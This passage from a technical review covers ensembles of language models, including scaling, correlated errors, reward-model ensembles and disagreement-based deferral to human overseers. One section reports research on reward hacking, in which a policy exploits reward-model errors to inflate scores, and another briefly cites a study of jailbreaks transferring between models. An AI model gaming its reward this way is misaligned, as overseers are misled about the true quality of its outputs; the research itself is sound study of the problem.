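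In one experiment from the same paper, the researchers trained eight copies of a shared Llama 3.2 checkpoint with 3 billion weights on the same 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. One copy averaged 35.8% on three mathematics tests, and the ensemble of eight averaged 40.6%. A single copy trained on the full 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%, although with less careful settings. Members that share a checkpoint can therefore still make errors different enough for an ensemble to help when the new data are limited.

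Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, asked when ensembling becomes the best use of a fixed amount of compute. They fitted a scaling law to models trained on 25 to 400 million tokens. According to their rule of thumb, a developer with U different tokens should train at least two members once the budget exceeds about

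14,000 × U^1.9 arithmetic operations.

For 100 million tokens, this is about 2.2 × 10^19 operations, enough to train a model with 1.2 billion weights for about 30 passes over the data. In tests using up to 10^20 operations, ensembles kept improving with more compute, while even well-tuned single models eventually got worse.

The rule gives a very different answer for large datasets. With 10 trillion tokens, the threshold would be about 7 × 10^28 operations, enough to train a model with more than a quadrillion weights on all the data once. This extrapolates over more than four orders of magnitude in data, so the exact figure is unreliable. But it suggests that success on small, repeated datasets does not carry over to developers with plenty of text.

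Older image experiments fit this account. In *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles*, Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues (2020) compared one large network with several medium-sized networks that had the same total number of weights. They trained the networks for 200 passes over CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Together, the medium-sized networks had higher accuracy and lower log loss, even when their combined size was below the usual size of a single network.

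This seems to contradict Abe and colleagues' finding that four ResNet-18s tied with one network four times as wide. But making every layer four times as wide gives a network about 16 times as many weights, so the wide network would have had about four times as many as the whole ensemble. The ensemble could therefore still beat a single network of its own size.

Lobacheva and colleagues also found that larger networks gained less from ensembling. They suspected that the large networks needed more regularization (methods such as weight decay that limit overfitting), but could not rule out a loss of diversity.

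### Whether one larger model is enough

Whether an ensemble or one larger model has lower average loss depends mainly on how much text is available. With plenty of fresh text, the larger model was usually better at the sizes tested, which supports Abe and colleagues. With little text and enough compute, ensembles were better.

The results provide less evidence about ensembles of models fine-tuned from one checkpoint. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' late branches kept only about 30% of the spread of independent models. Reducing c to 30% of its value in the earlier example would raise the threshold about 3,000-fold, so such a pair would be unlikely to beat a model twice the size of each member. The pair would cost much less to train, however, and a developer might want it for its warnings, which average loss does not measure.

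More pretraining runs at large sizes would settle several open questions. The largest group of three matching runs in the study had 9.7 billion weights per model. The data so far fit two descriptions equally well. In the first, the whole reducible loss follows a power law, and in the second, only its invisible part does. The two descriptions give different visible shares at larger sizes, and the first would eventually put the visible share above 100%.

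Researchers can test the crossover without knowing E, because E cancels when one loss is subtracted from another. They would need only three runs at each size step: two models with N weights and different random seeds, and one with 2N weights. Runs with 20 billion or more weights per member would begin to test the range predicted for DataDecide. For a fair comparison, a fourth run should train a single model with the pair's total compute and the best balance of size and data.

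## Whether separately pretrained models make different mistakes

A pretrain ensemble improves on a fine-tune ensemble only if models from different pretraining runs make different mistakes. The smallest change between runs is a different random seed. Developers can also pretrain members on different text, or combine models with different architectures from different companies. With these larger changes, members may share fewer mistakes, but it is also harder to find members of equal quality.

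### Five pretraining runs of one model

Gleave and Irving suspected that their reward models agreed too much because they came from one checkpoint. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this using T5, a language model that is now old and small. They pretrained it five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion weights). Runs of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of web text, since no run used the whole dataset.

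The researchers then fine-tuned every checkpoint five times, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task. The three tasks were scoring summaries of Reddit posts, scoring an assistant's replies, and assessing whether a news summary was consistent with its article.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. At the largest size, average accuracy was 71.4% on Reddit summaries, 69.2% on replies and 91.3% on news, with standard deviations below one percentage point.

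The models differed more when Eisenstein and colleagues used them to choose between new outputs. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers to a prompt and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. The table shows how often two reward models picked the same answer:

| Task | Weights | Same pretraining run | Different pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best of 64 | 220 million | 59% | 30% |
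| Summaries, best of 64 | 770 million | 55% | 26% |
| Summaries, best of 64 | 3 billion | 43% | 26% |
| Replies, best of 32 | 220 million | 55% | 32% |
| Replies, best of 32 | 770 million | 51% | 32% |
| Replies, best of 32 | 3 billion | 47% | 35% |

Random picks would match 1.6% of the time for summaries and 3.1% for replies. The gap between the two columns narrows as models get larger, mainly because larger models from the same run disagree more. Zhong and colleagues saw a similar trend in BERT.

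Reward models can pick different answers without making mistakes, since several answers may be equally good. Scoring each pick with other reward models gives better evidence. The largest models gave an average summary a score of 0.67. The summary picked as the best of 64 scored 2.88 from the model that picked it, 2.63 from models from the same pretraining run, and 2.35 from models from other runs. Scores from the same run were therefore 0.25 lower than the picking model's, and scores from other runs were 0.53 lower, so the same-run scores revealed only 47% of the overestimate that the other-run scores revealed.

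The corresponding figures for the two smaller sizes were 27% and 29%. On replies, the figures rose from 36% to 48% to 59% as the models grew. A shared checkpoint hid a large part of the overestimate at every size, but less of it in larger models. These figures would not include any overestimate that all the pretraining runs shared.

### Gains from averaging and from conservative scoring

Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models and used them for the same kind of selection. The win rate is how often a larger reward model scored the selected answer higher than one the language model wrote without selection.

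| Task | Weights per member | One reward model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries | 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries | 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Replies | 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

At the largest size, the fine-tune ensemble achieved about two fifths of the pretrain ensemble's gain on summaries and 70% of it on replies.

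The judge was trained on the same human preferences as the ensembles, so it may have made some of the same errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with PaLM 2 as the judge, a general language model that had not been trained on those preferences. The pretrain ensemble was again significantly better on summaries. On replies, the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly, but both beat a single reward model.

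These win rates come from averaging the members' scores. The researchers also tried a conservative rule that subtracts the standard deviation from the average, so an answer loses points when the members disagree about it. Suppose five members all give one answer a score of 1 and give another answer scores of 3, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The second answer has the higher average, 1.1, but subtracting its standard deviation of 0.97 leaves 0.13, so the rule would choose the first answer, which still scores 1.

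This rule makes sense only if the members' scores are on a common scale. Human comparisons show only which of two answers is better, so a reward model could add any constant to all its scores for one prompt and still fit the comparisons. Members with different constants would seem to disagree. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a training penalty that kept the sum of the two scores in each comparison close to zero.

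Conservative scoring mostly did no better than averaging. With the largest pretrain ensemble, its win rate was 89.5% on summaries and 79.7% on replies, compared with 90.0% and 81.6% for averaging. With the smallest models, it raised the win rate on summaries slightly, from 72.1% to 73.1%. Separate pretraining improved the choices mainly because averaging cancelled some errors, not because disagreement between members revealed them.

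### Failures that survived separate pretraining

Best-of-n selection can only choose among answers that a language model has already written. Reinforcement learning instead trains the model to write answers that score highly. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the language model learns to exploit errors in the reward model and its answers get worse while their scores rise. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the language model close to its original behaviour.

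When Eisenstein and colleagues used the smallest reward models to train for better replies, halving this penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the larger judge's scores:

| | Penalty 0.05 | Penalty 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Fine-tune ensemble | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Pretrain ensemble | 1.75 | 1.22 |

The pretrain ensemble was the most resistant to reward hacking. With larger reward models, the judge's scores for pretrain ensembles did not decline. PaLM 2 detected more reward hacking than the judge did, which suggests that the judge shared some of the ensembles' errors.

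On the news task, separate pretraining made little difference, and neither kind of ensemble helped much. All the models rewarded short summaries, which contain fewer claims that could be wrong.

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for particular habits that training had exaggerated, and found several that pretrain ensembles did not prevent:

- **Lists.** About 8% of the replies in the human preference data were in a list format. After training with the ensemble, the share was about half.
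- **Length and copying.** Reddit summaries became twice as long, and the longest sequence they shared with the original post also doubled.
- **Missing detail.** News summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

The researchers suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty reasonably well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data. Reinforcement learning moves the answers far from that data, where all the reward models may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

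They did not test this explanation separately, and the habits may have more than one cause. The human preference data slightly favoured longer summaries and more copying. Every member learned from those data, so a new pretraining run is not likely to remove the association. The preference data did not favour lists, so that habit must have another source, possibly something the pretraining runs had in common, such as the web text they all sampled from.

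### Other evidence on seeds and what they cost

A new seed usually changes both the starting weights and the order of the training data. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that changing both in their small language models produced only about 4% more spread than changing the starting weights alone. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 1.3 billion weights had substantially different scores on several benchmarks even when the data order was fixed.

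*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared which attacks got past the safety training of different models. Results correlated at 0.985 between models from the same pretrained checkpoint and at 0.814 between models from separate runs of the same training recipe. A model pretrained again with the original seed, but on different hardware and software, was only slightly more similar to the first model than one pretrained with a new seed, so separate runs seem to diverge even when the seed is the same.

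van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, measured agreement on ordinary multiple-choice questions. They added nine new pretraining runs at each of five sizes in the Pythia family, from 14 million to 410 million weights. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. On two sets of science questions, kappa was about 0.5 at the end of pretraining. If each of four options is equally popular, this means that two runs give the same answer 62.5% of the time.

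Kappa doesn't distinguish shared mistakes from shared right answers, so this figure shows only that the runs are far from identical. Two of the ten runs at the largest size had sudden jumps in their training loss and unusual accuracy. The members of an ensemble that included such a run would disagree more, for a reason that has little to do with missing knowledge.

The main drawback of separate pretraining is the compute it requires, which is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of training tokens. By that estimate, all 45 new Pythia runs together used about half as much compute as one run of the 12-billion-weight Pythia model. Researchers can therefore study seeds in small models with fairly little compute, but a developer who wants five copies of a large model has to do five large runs. The ensemble also needs five full sets of weights, unlike a LoRA ensemble.

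Researchers can avoid the pretraining cost by using models that others have released:

| Models | Separate pretraining runs |
|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | 25 of one BERT design |
| Pythia, with the new runs | 10 at each of five sizes up to 410 million weights |
| T5, from Eisenstein and colleagues | 5 at each of three sizes up to 3 billion weights |
| DataDecide | 3 for the main training recipe at about 1 billion weights |
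| Delphi | 3 at each of eleven sizes up to 9.7 billion weights |

van der Wal and colleagues also describe ten runs of a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model, but their developers have not released them.

### Different pretraining data

Pretraining runs that differ only in seed draw their text from the same source. If that source lacks a fact or often repeats a falsehood, every resulting model is likely to have the same gap or error. Disagreement between members trained on different sources could reveal some of these errors.

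The best evidence for this is indirect, such as the advantage that Mustafa and colleagues' specialized image networks had under distribution shift. *Self-Supervised Pretraining Improves Self-Supervised Pretraining* (2021) compared image models that began from different base models, such as one pretrained with labels and one without. It divided the number of mistakes two models shared by the number made by at least one of them. The result was typically between 0.5 and 0.6, so 40–50% of the mistakes were made by only one of the two models. Models with the same base usually shared a larger fraction, but this difference became less consistent after about 50,000 training steps. The base models differed in how they were trained, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

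No published test seems to change only the pretraining data of language models and then measure whether their ordinary mistakes become less alike. The DataDecide models trained on C4 and on the Dolma mixture share a design, so they could be used for such a test. Researchers could measure how often two C4 models trained from different seeds give the same wrong answer, and how often a C4 model and a Dolma model do. If the C4 and Dolma models did so much less often, that would suggest that changing the data reduces shared mistakes more than changing the seed does.

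Pretraining each member on different text requires extra pretraining runs and more than one good source of text. Large web collections overlap, so two of them may have the same gaps and falsehoods. Dividing one collection between the members would avoid the overlap but give each member less to learn from, a drawback shared with bagging.

### Different architectures and developers

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* notes that the spread in predictions among models of one design can't measure the error that comes from the design itself. Combining models with different architectures could expose some of that error.

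*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) trained different kinds of model on the same data, which is close to a controlled test of architecture. The models' errors were positively correlated in every comparison, whether on tabular, image or text data, and similar architectures tended to make more similar errors. Random forests and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees, made especially similar errors. Some correlation was inevitable, because random noise in the labels affects every model's measured error. The models were trained for particular tasks, and there seems to be no comparable test of large language models.

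The models compared in studies of existing language models usually differ in developer, architecture, size and training data all at once. In the largest comparison of this kind, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Helm. For each pair of models, they counted how often both gave the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

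| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if wrong answers were random | 13% | 33% |

Changing the developer and architecture reduced shared errors only a little. According to Kim and colleagues' regression on the Hugging Face data, two otherwise average models that shared neither would give the same wrong answer about 40% of the time. A shared developer added 6.6 percentage points, and a shared base architecture 7.6. More accurate models made more similar errors, even after the researchers controlled for developer and architecture.

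Company names also don't reliably indicate how different two models are. Among the Helm models, one from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although no public statement links the two.

Using models from several developers requires no new pretraining, but whoever builds the ensemble has little control over the models' quality and often cannot find out what training data the models have in common. Finished answers are easier to pool than next-word probabilities, which are difficult to combine unless the models divide text into the same tokens.

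### How often unrelated models would match

The random baselines of 13% and 33% are too low, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and 70% of the models that get it wrong choose the first, while 15% choose each of the others. Two models drawn at random from this group would match with probability

0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.535.

Even if the two models had nothing in common beyond the general appeal of the first option, their match rate would be 53.5%, close to the 60% on Helm. Errors in the answer key could also inflate the figures, because two models that both gave the true answer would count as making the same mistake. This may partly explain why accurate models seem to make similar errors, since a larger share of their supposed mistakes could come from the key.

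Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter baseline. They compared 38 language models on ten benchmarks, asking each question five times. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often wrong answers to a question would match, then combined this with the pair's own error rates to get an expected number of matches. They scored the excess of observed over expected matches from 0 (no excess) to 1 (the largest possible excess). Averages for groups of pairs were typically around 0.1 to 0.2, a much smaller excess than the raw match rates suggest.

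This baseline can understate shared error, which the random baseline overstates. If nearly all language models have learned the same falsehood, the other 36 models will make it look like a tempting answer, and the correction will subtract the agreement on it. But the members of an ensemble built from these models would still share the mistake, and their agreement would wrongly suggest that the answer was right.

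Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to choose models whose errors differ. Comparing the meanings of two models' answers to open-ended prompts did not help, since the average excess was 0.14 for both the most similar and the least similar pairs. A measure based on file compression worked better. Two texts with common patterns take up less space when compressed together, so Tieman and Markou used compression to measure how much the models' answers had in common, correcting for how often each character occurred. The average excess fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. The relationship was fairly weak, and they did not test whether choosing dissimilar models improves an ensemble.

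A preference for certain answer letters can also look like shared gaps in knowledge. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, gave 24 small and mid-sized models 500 multiple-choice questions and looked for groups of questions that the models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern depended on the letter of the right answer. When Ali moved the options to new letters, the pattern still followed the letters rather than the questions. Much of it came from one 1-billion-parameter model, which chose "A" 81% of the time.

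Ali then counted an answer as correct only if the model was right with the options in all four positions. Little of the pattern remained, and two pairs of near-identical models accounted for most of what did. The analysis concerns which questions models get wrong, not whether they choose the same wrong option, so it doesn't refute Kim and colleagues. But it shows why researchers should reorder the answer options before treating matching errors as a sign of missing knowledge.

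### Forecasts and estimates

Questions with numerical answers avoid the problem of tempting options but need their own baselines. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models from different companies, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to forecast 568 yes-or-no events whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"). The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and Spiro concludes from this that the three behave almost like a single forecaster.

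That conclusion is too strong, because the same outcome appears in both errors. Suppose that half of the events happen and two forecasters each choose a random number between 0 and 1. The outcomes have a variance of 1/4 and the forecasts have a variance of 1/12, so the correlation between the two forecasters' errors is

(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75.

These forecasters have nothing in common, but their errors correlate almost as strongly as those of the three models. The models were much better than random, so they need a different baseline. If two calibrated forecasters had an average squared error of 0.175, about the same as the models', and their forecasts were related only through the outcomes, the correlation between their errors would be 0.70. The models' correlation of 0.77 is therefore modest evidence of shared error. Better evidence is that all three models overestimated the chance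 of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts would not remove that bias.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, studied language models' rough estimates of quantities. They collected 2.5 million answers to 529 questions from 15 models with 3 to 72 billion weights. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an answer of 10,000 when the truth is 100 has an error of 2.

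Two answers to a question from the same model had errors with a correlation of 0.906, compared with 0.591 for answers from different models. The researchers converted these figures into an effective number of independent answers,

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where N is the number of answers and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Thirty answers from one model were worth 1.10 independent answers. Thirty answers with the lower correlation would be worth 1.65, which is better but far from thirty. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than models from different families.

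Here too, both models' errors are measured from the same right answer. All the models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, which would create some correlation even if they had little else in common. After Fortuna and Bertalanič removed this trend, the correlation between models' average errors on each question was still between 0.60 and 0.69. They also checked the answer key and found possible errors in 5.5% of the questions, too few to explain the result. This is stronger evidence of shared error than Spiro's, although it doesn't show whether the cause is shared training data or something about the questions. The tests included no frontier models and were run with extended reasoning switched off, so stronger current systems may behave differently.

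### What mixing models gains

Models from different developers often differ in quality, and adding a worse model can cancel the benefit of diversity. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that an ensemble of unequal members can outperform their average without outperforming the best member.

Suppose two models have no overall bias, their typical errors are σ₁ and σ₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. The expected squared error of their average is

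(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂) / 4.

The average beats the better model only if this is less than σ₁². The table shows how much larger the second model's typical error can be before the average becomes worse than the first model alone:

| Correlation between errors | Largest useful σ₂ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 73% above σ₁ |
| 0.6 | 23% above σ₁ |
| 0.9 | 5% above σ₁ |

With correlations like those Fortuna and Bertalanič found between different models, an equal-weight mixture needs members of fairly similar quality.

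Their tests of mixtures fit this. They combined five models of similar accuracy and compared the mixture with teams that each used five answers from one of those models. The mixture's error was 6.6% lower than the average for those teams, but not significantly lower than that of the best one. They tried 4,928 mixtures in all, and none was significantly better than a team using only the most accurate model. Among mixtures of five models, the mixture's error depended almost entirely on the members' average error (a correlation of 0.98) and hardly at all on how similar their errors were.

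Combining different image models gave a similarly small gain in the 2026 GOOSE challenge, a competition to label every pixel in outdoor images taken by robots. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report for the ICRA 2026 GOOSE 2D Fine-Grained Semantic Segmentation Challenge*, used three pretrained vision encoders, which turn images into features. DINOv3 learned from images alone, SigLIP2 from images paired with text, and InternImage from labelled images. For each object category, the ensemble gave more weight to the encoders that did best on it in validation.

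The ensemble came second in the competition with a score of 75.40%, where 100% means that the predicted and true regions overlap perfectly. DINOv3 alone scored 75.12%, only 0.28 percentage points lower, although the ensemble's three encoders have about 3.8 billion weights in total, 4.5 times as many as DINOv3. On validation images, Wang and colleagues gained about 1.5 points by averaging a single model's predictions over resized and flipped copies of each image.

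The other two encoders were more than 2 points worse than DINOv3 on validation images, and their weaker predictions may have cancelled much of the benefit of diversity. The small gain therefore doesn't show that the encoders made the same mistakes. To separate the effect of lower accuracy from that of shared mistakes, researchers would need to compare the mixture with three equally accurate encoders that differ only in their pretraining seed.

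## Whether disagreement can decide when a system asks for help

Even when ensemble members make different mistakes, their disagreement is a useful warning only if it occurs on the decisions that would go wrong. The simplest way to use this warning is to have the system act when disagreement is below a fixed threshold and otherwise defer to a person or another overseer.

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) gives a decision rule for repeated runs of one agent, which works equally well for ensemble members. The agreement score s is the share of runs that give the most common answer. The system acts if s is at least a threshold τ and asks for help otherwise. Its selective risk is the error rate among the decisions on which it acts. With five members and τ = 0.8, it acts on a vote of four to one and asks for help on three to two. With τ = 1, it acts only when all members agree, including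 when they all give the same wrong answer.

### A theoretical model of deference

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, proved that a related rule can prevent disasters that nobody has foreseen. Their idealized agent chooses actions to earn reward, and a mentor, such as a person, can choose an action in its place. The agent considers many world-models, each a hypothesis about what its actions lead to, and updates their probabilities as it observes more. At every step it does the following:

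1. It takes the most probable world-models until their total probability exceeds β, for example 95%.
2. For each plan, it finds the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts. It prefers the plan with the best worst case.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates the reward it could expect if the mentor took over.
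4. It defers if that reward exceeds its own best worst case by more than a random positive margin, or if its own best worst case is zero.

Its advantage over the threshold rule is that when the world-models disagree about a risky action but agree that another is good, the agent takes the good one without asking for help.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor would, while its chance of asking for help falls towards zero. They also prove that if β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably not cause an event that has never happened before, even one its designers could not have described.

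The proof uses a world-model that matches the true one until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event happens, both models make the same predictions, so no observation can count against the pessimistic one. If β is high enough, the agent keeps this model in its set, and any plan that causes the event immediately has a worst case of zero. The chance that the protection fails is at most

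(1 − β)/w,

where w is the probability the agent gave the pessimistic model at the start. If w is 0.1%, a 99% guarantee requires a β of 99.999%.

The theorem assumes that the agent's set of world-models contains the truth, along with a pessimistic model for every event the agent should avoid. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that no computer could run the agent with a set that large. An ensemble of fine-tuned models might have five members, all wrong in the same way. Suppose an action would earn nothing, but the members predict rewards between 0.80 and 0.84. The worst case is 0.80, so the system acts. One member that predicted zero would have stopped it. The theorem assumes such a member exists, but a developer has to create it, and another fine-tuning run from the same checkpoint may not produce one.

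### Errors caught at a fixed number of requests

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and 100 are wrong. On 60 of those errors, all members make the same mistake with the same confidence, so their disagreement is zero. If the system asks for help only when disagreement reaches a threshold, any threshold above zero can catch at most 40 errors. Once those 40 are caught, lowering the threshold only adds requests about correct decisions, until it reaches zero and the system asks about everything.

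In *MOSAIC* (2026), three expert models with deliberately varied skills agreed on 960 of 2,100 hard multiple-choice questions, and 82.92% of those answers were right. That leaves about 164 mistakes that counting votes cannot reveal, although errors in the answer key may account for some of them.

A fair way to score a rule is to fix the number of requests that people can handle and count the errors they would catch. Random requests are the first comparison. The second is one model's own uncertainty, which takes a fifth as much computation as a five-member ensemble. With 100 requests, the example might give these results:

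| Rule | Errors caught | Error rate on the other 900 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Random requests | 10 | 10.0% |
| Disagreement, best case | 44 | 6.3% |
| One model's uncertainty | 50 | 5.6% |
| Perfect ranking | 100 | 0% |

In the best case, ranking by disagreement puts the 40 detectable errors first. The other 60 requests are no better than random and catch about four more errors. The third row assumes that one model is unsure about 30 of the 60 shared errors and 20 of the other 40. This is possible because members can agree while each is unsure, as in Young's coin example. Even at its best, disagreement could therefore be less useful than a single model's confidence.

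Most studies report AUROC, the detection score introduced earlier, but apply it to wrong and right answers instead of unfamiliar and familiar inputs. It averages over all thresholds, so two rules with the same score can catch different numbers of errors at the one threshold a developer uses. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues argue in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) for testing at the low error rates a deployed system would have to meet. They also found that abstention based on entropy was unreliable in some language models, and that adding a signal of whether the answer was correct generally helped. A rule should therefore at least beat a single model's entropy, but doing so does not show that the rule is safe.

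### Spread against one model's entropy

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared how well disagreement and entropy predict a language model's error at particular points in a text. They measured this error as the distance between the members' predictions and a stronger model's, as in their check on the visible share. For each signal, they fitted a straight line to predict the error and tested it on new passages. The table shows how much of the variation in error each signal explained for the largest models tested in each public family.

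| Models | Weights per member | Geometric spread | One model's entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 410 million | 35.1% | 26.5% |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 598 million | 27.3% | 12.7% |
| Qwen pairs | about 14 billion | 53.6% | 9.6% |
| Delphi | 9.7 billion | 34.7% | 11.6% |

Spread was a better predictor than entropy in all four families, and much better in the two with the largest models. Entropy has a weakness here because it also includes the text's aleatoric uncertainty. But in the researchers' own byte-level models, which had at most 51 million weights, entropy predicted better at every size.

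These results are more encouraging than Gleave and Irving's highest correlation of 0.36, but their ensemble members came from separate pretraining runs or, in the Qwen pairs, from successive generations. An ensemble fine-tuned from one checkpoint would probably have less spread, and nobody knows how well that spread would rank the inputs. A small spread can still rank inputs well, as it did in the singular value ensemble.

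For Qwen and Delphi, the stronger model was a larger one from the same family, so a mistake it shared with the members did not count as an error. The test therefore misses some of the shared errors that matter most for deference. It also measures errors in next-word probabilities, which may not match errors in a system's decisions.

### Checking answers with a separately pretrained model

Zhou and colleagues' pairs of image models are a more direct test of deferral. As described earlier, adding the small model nearly always helped separate right answers from wrong ones, even when that model was too weak to improve the answers themselves. A bigger second model did not reliably help more. Calibration barely changed, because the researchers had already corrected each model's confidence on held-out data. A well-calibrated system can therefore still improve its choice of which images to refer.

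In one of their experiments, they fine-tuned 32 copies of a large model from one checkpoint, selected copies that worked well together, and averaged their weights into one model. Pairing this model with a small, separately pretrained one improved accuracy and the choice of images to refer. But averaging the weights had removed any disagreement between the copies, so the experiment does not show whether that disagreement would have worked as well as a second pretraining run.

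Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, did something similar with language models of up to 8 billion weights. One model answered a question, and a second model read the answer. They measured the second model's surprise as

exp(−(1/T) Σ log p_t),

where p_t is the probability it gave to token t of an answer with T tokens. If it gave every token a probability of 0.5, its surprise would be 2, and if it gave every token 0.01, its surprise would be 100.

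On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, surprise averaged an AUROC of 72.7%, compared with 59.5% for the first model's entropy. In one pair, surprise was nine times as high when only the first model was wrong as in all other cases, including those where both models were wrong. So the second model was useful mainly when it did not share the first model's mistake.

Gorbett and Jana also compared surprise with two slower methods. One checks whether the second model gives a different answer. The other draws ten answers from the first model and measures how much their meanings vary. The table gives average AUROC for pairs in which the second model was more accurate than the first by over five percentage points.

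| Signal | MMLU | Trivia with a passage | Trivia without a passage | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten answers from the first model | 61.1% | 74.7% | 80.4% | 72.8% |
| Second model's surprise | 74.9% | 67.9% | 76.1% | 62.3% |
| Second model's answer differs | 75.6% | 78.2% | 78.9% | 89.8% |

Plain disagreement between two models was the best of these signals on three of the four tests. Part of the advantage may come from the second model's greater accuracy. On MMLU, though, surprise worked about equally well whatever the accuracy gap, and models of similar size from different families did well. On trivia with a passage, a more accurate second model helped. When Qwen checked the trivia answers of Mistral, which was almost equally accurate, surprise scored 42%, worse than guessing, while Mistral's own entropy scored 84.7%.

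The researchers also let the first model pass questions to the second, which is a form of asking for help. They calculated the share of the accuracy gap between the models that this recovered, averaged over all possible numbers of requests. They say random requests score 0, but by their formula random requests would recover half of the gap. On MMLU, requests based on surprise recovered 80% of the gap and those based on entropy recovered 55%, so entropy was only slightly better than random.

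In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) used five models with 7 to 9 billion weights from different developers. They took the average similarity among one model's own answers and subtracted the average similarity between those answers and the other models' answers. Suppose a model gives the same wrong date every time, so its answers have a similarity of 1. If their similarity to the other models' answers is 0.3, the difference is 0.7, which is a warning. If the other models were near-copies that gave the same date, the difference would be zero and there would be no warning. Hamidieh and colleagues therefore require members that are not nearly identical.

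Disagreement between models separated right answers from wrong ones best when a model answered consistently, which is when its own uncertainty gives no warning. Adding this disagreement to the variation in the model's own answers improved abstention across ten tasks. Both sides of the comparison used ten answers, either two from each of five models or ten from one. Disagreement helped most on questions with one right answer.

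### LoRA ensembles and abstention

The most direct test of a fine-tune ensemble comes from Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*. They trained five LoRA members on each of three language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, varying the rank, learning rate, data sample and parts of the network trained. They tested whether each signal could find wrong answers, and whether it could detect corrupted inputs, such as a question with the wrong passage attached. The AUROC results for Gemma were:

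| Task | Wrong answers: mutual information | Wrong answers: pooled entropy | Corrupted inputs: mutual information | Corrupted inputs: pooled entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation about a passage | 72.3% | 80.6% | 85.4% | 83.0% |
| Trivia with a passage | 78.7% | 84.7% | 72.3% | 68.3% |
| Trivia without a passage | 70.6% | 77.7% | 69.9% | 69.3% |
| Elementary science | 94.1% | 94.4% | 76.7% | 76.6% |
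| Harder science | 81.5% | 83.4% | 70.2% | 74.2% |

Disagreement was worse than pooled entropy at finding wrong answers on all five tasks, but slightly better at detecting corrupted inputs on four. Finding wrong answers matters more for a system that has to ask for help before making a mistake.

Suppose the system answers trivia questions without a passage and refers 200 of every 1,000 to a person. About 132 of the other 800 answers would be wrong if it chose which questions to refer by pooled entropy, and about 176 if it chose by mutual information. Both signals ranked the same answers, so the whole difference comes from which questions the system refers.

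Manchingal and colleagues recommend a different rule that needs no threshold. The system gives a single answer only if every member's probability for it is higher than any member's probability for any other answer. For example, if the members give answer A between 60% and 80%, and no member gives another answer more than 40%, the system answers A. If one member gave A only 45% and B 50%, the system would offer both. The lowest probability that any member gives the answer can also serve as a warning, because it falls both when one member disagrees and when all members are unsure. On Gemma, it detected wrong answers about as well as pooled entropy or better, and it was the best signal for corrupted inputs on every task. On Qwen, mutual information was better at detecting corrupted inputs.

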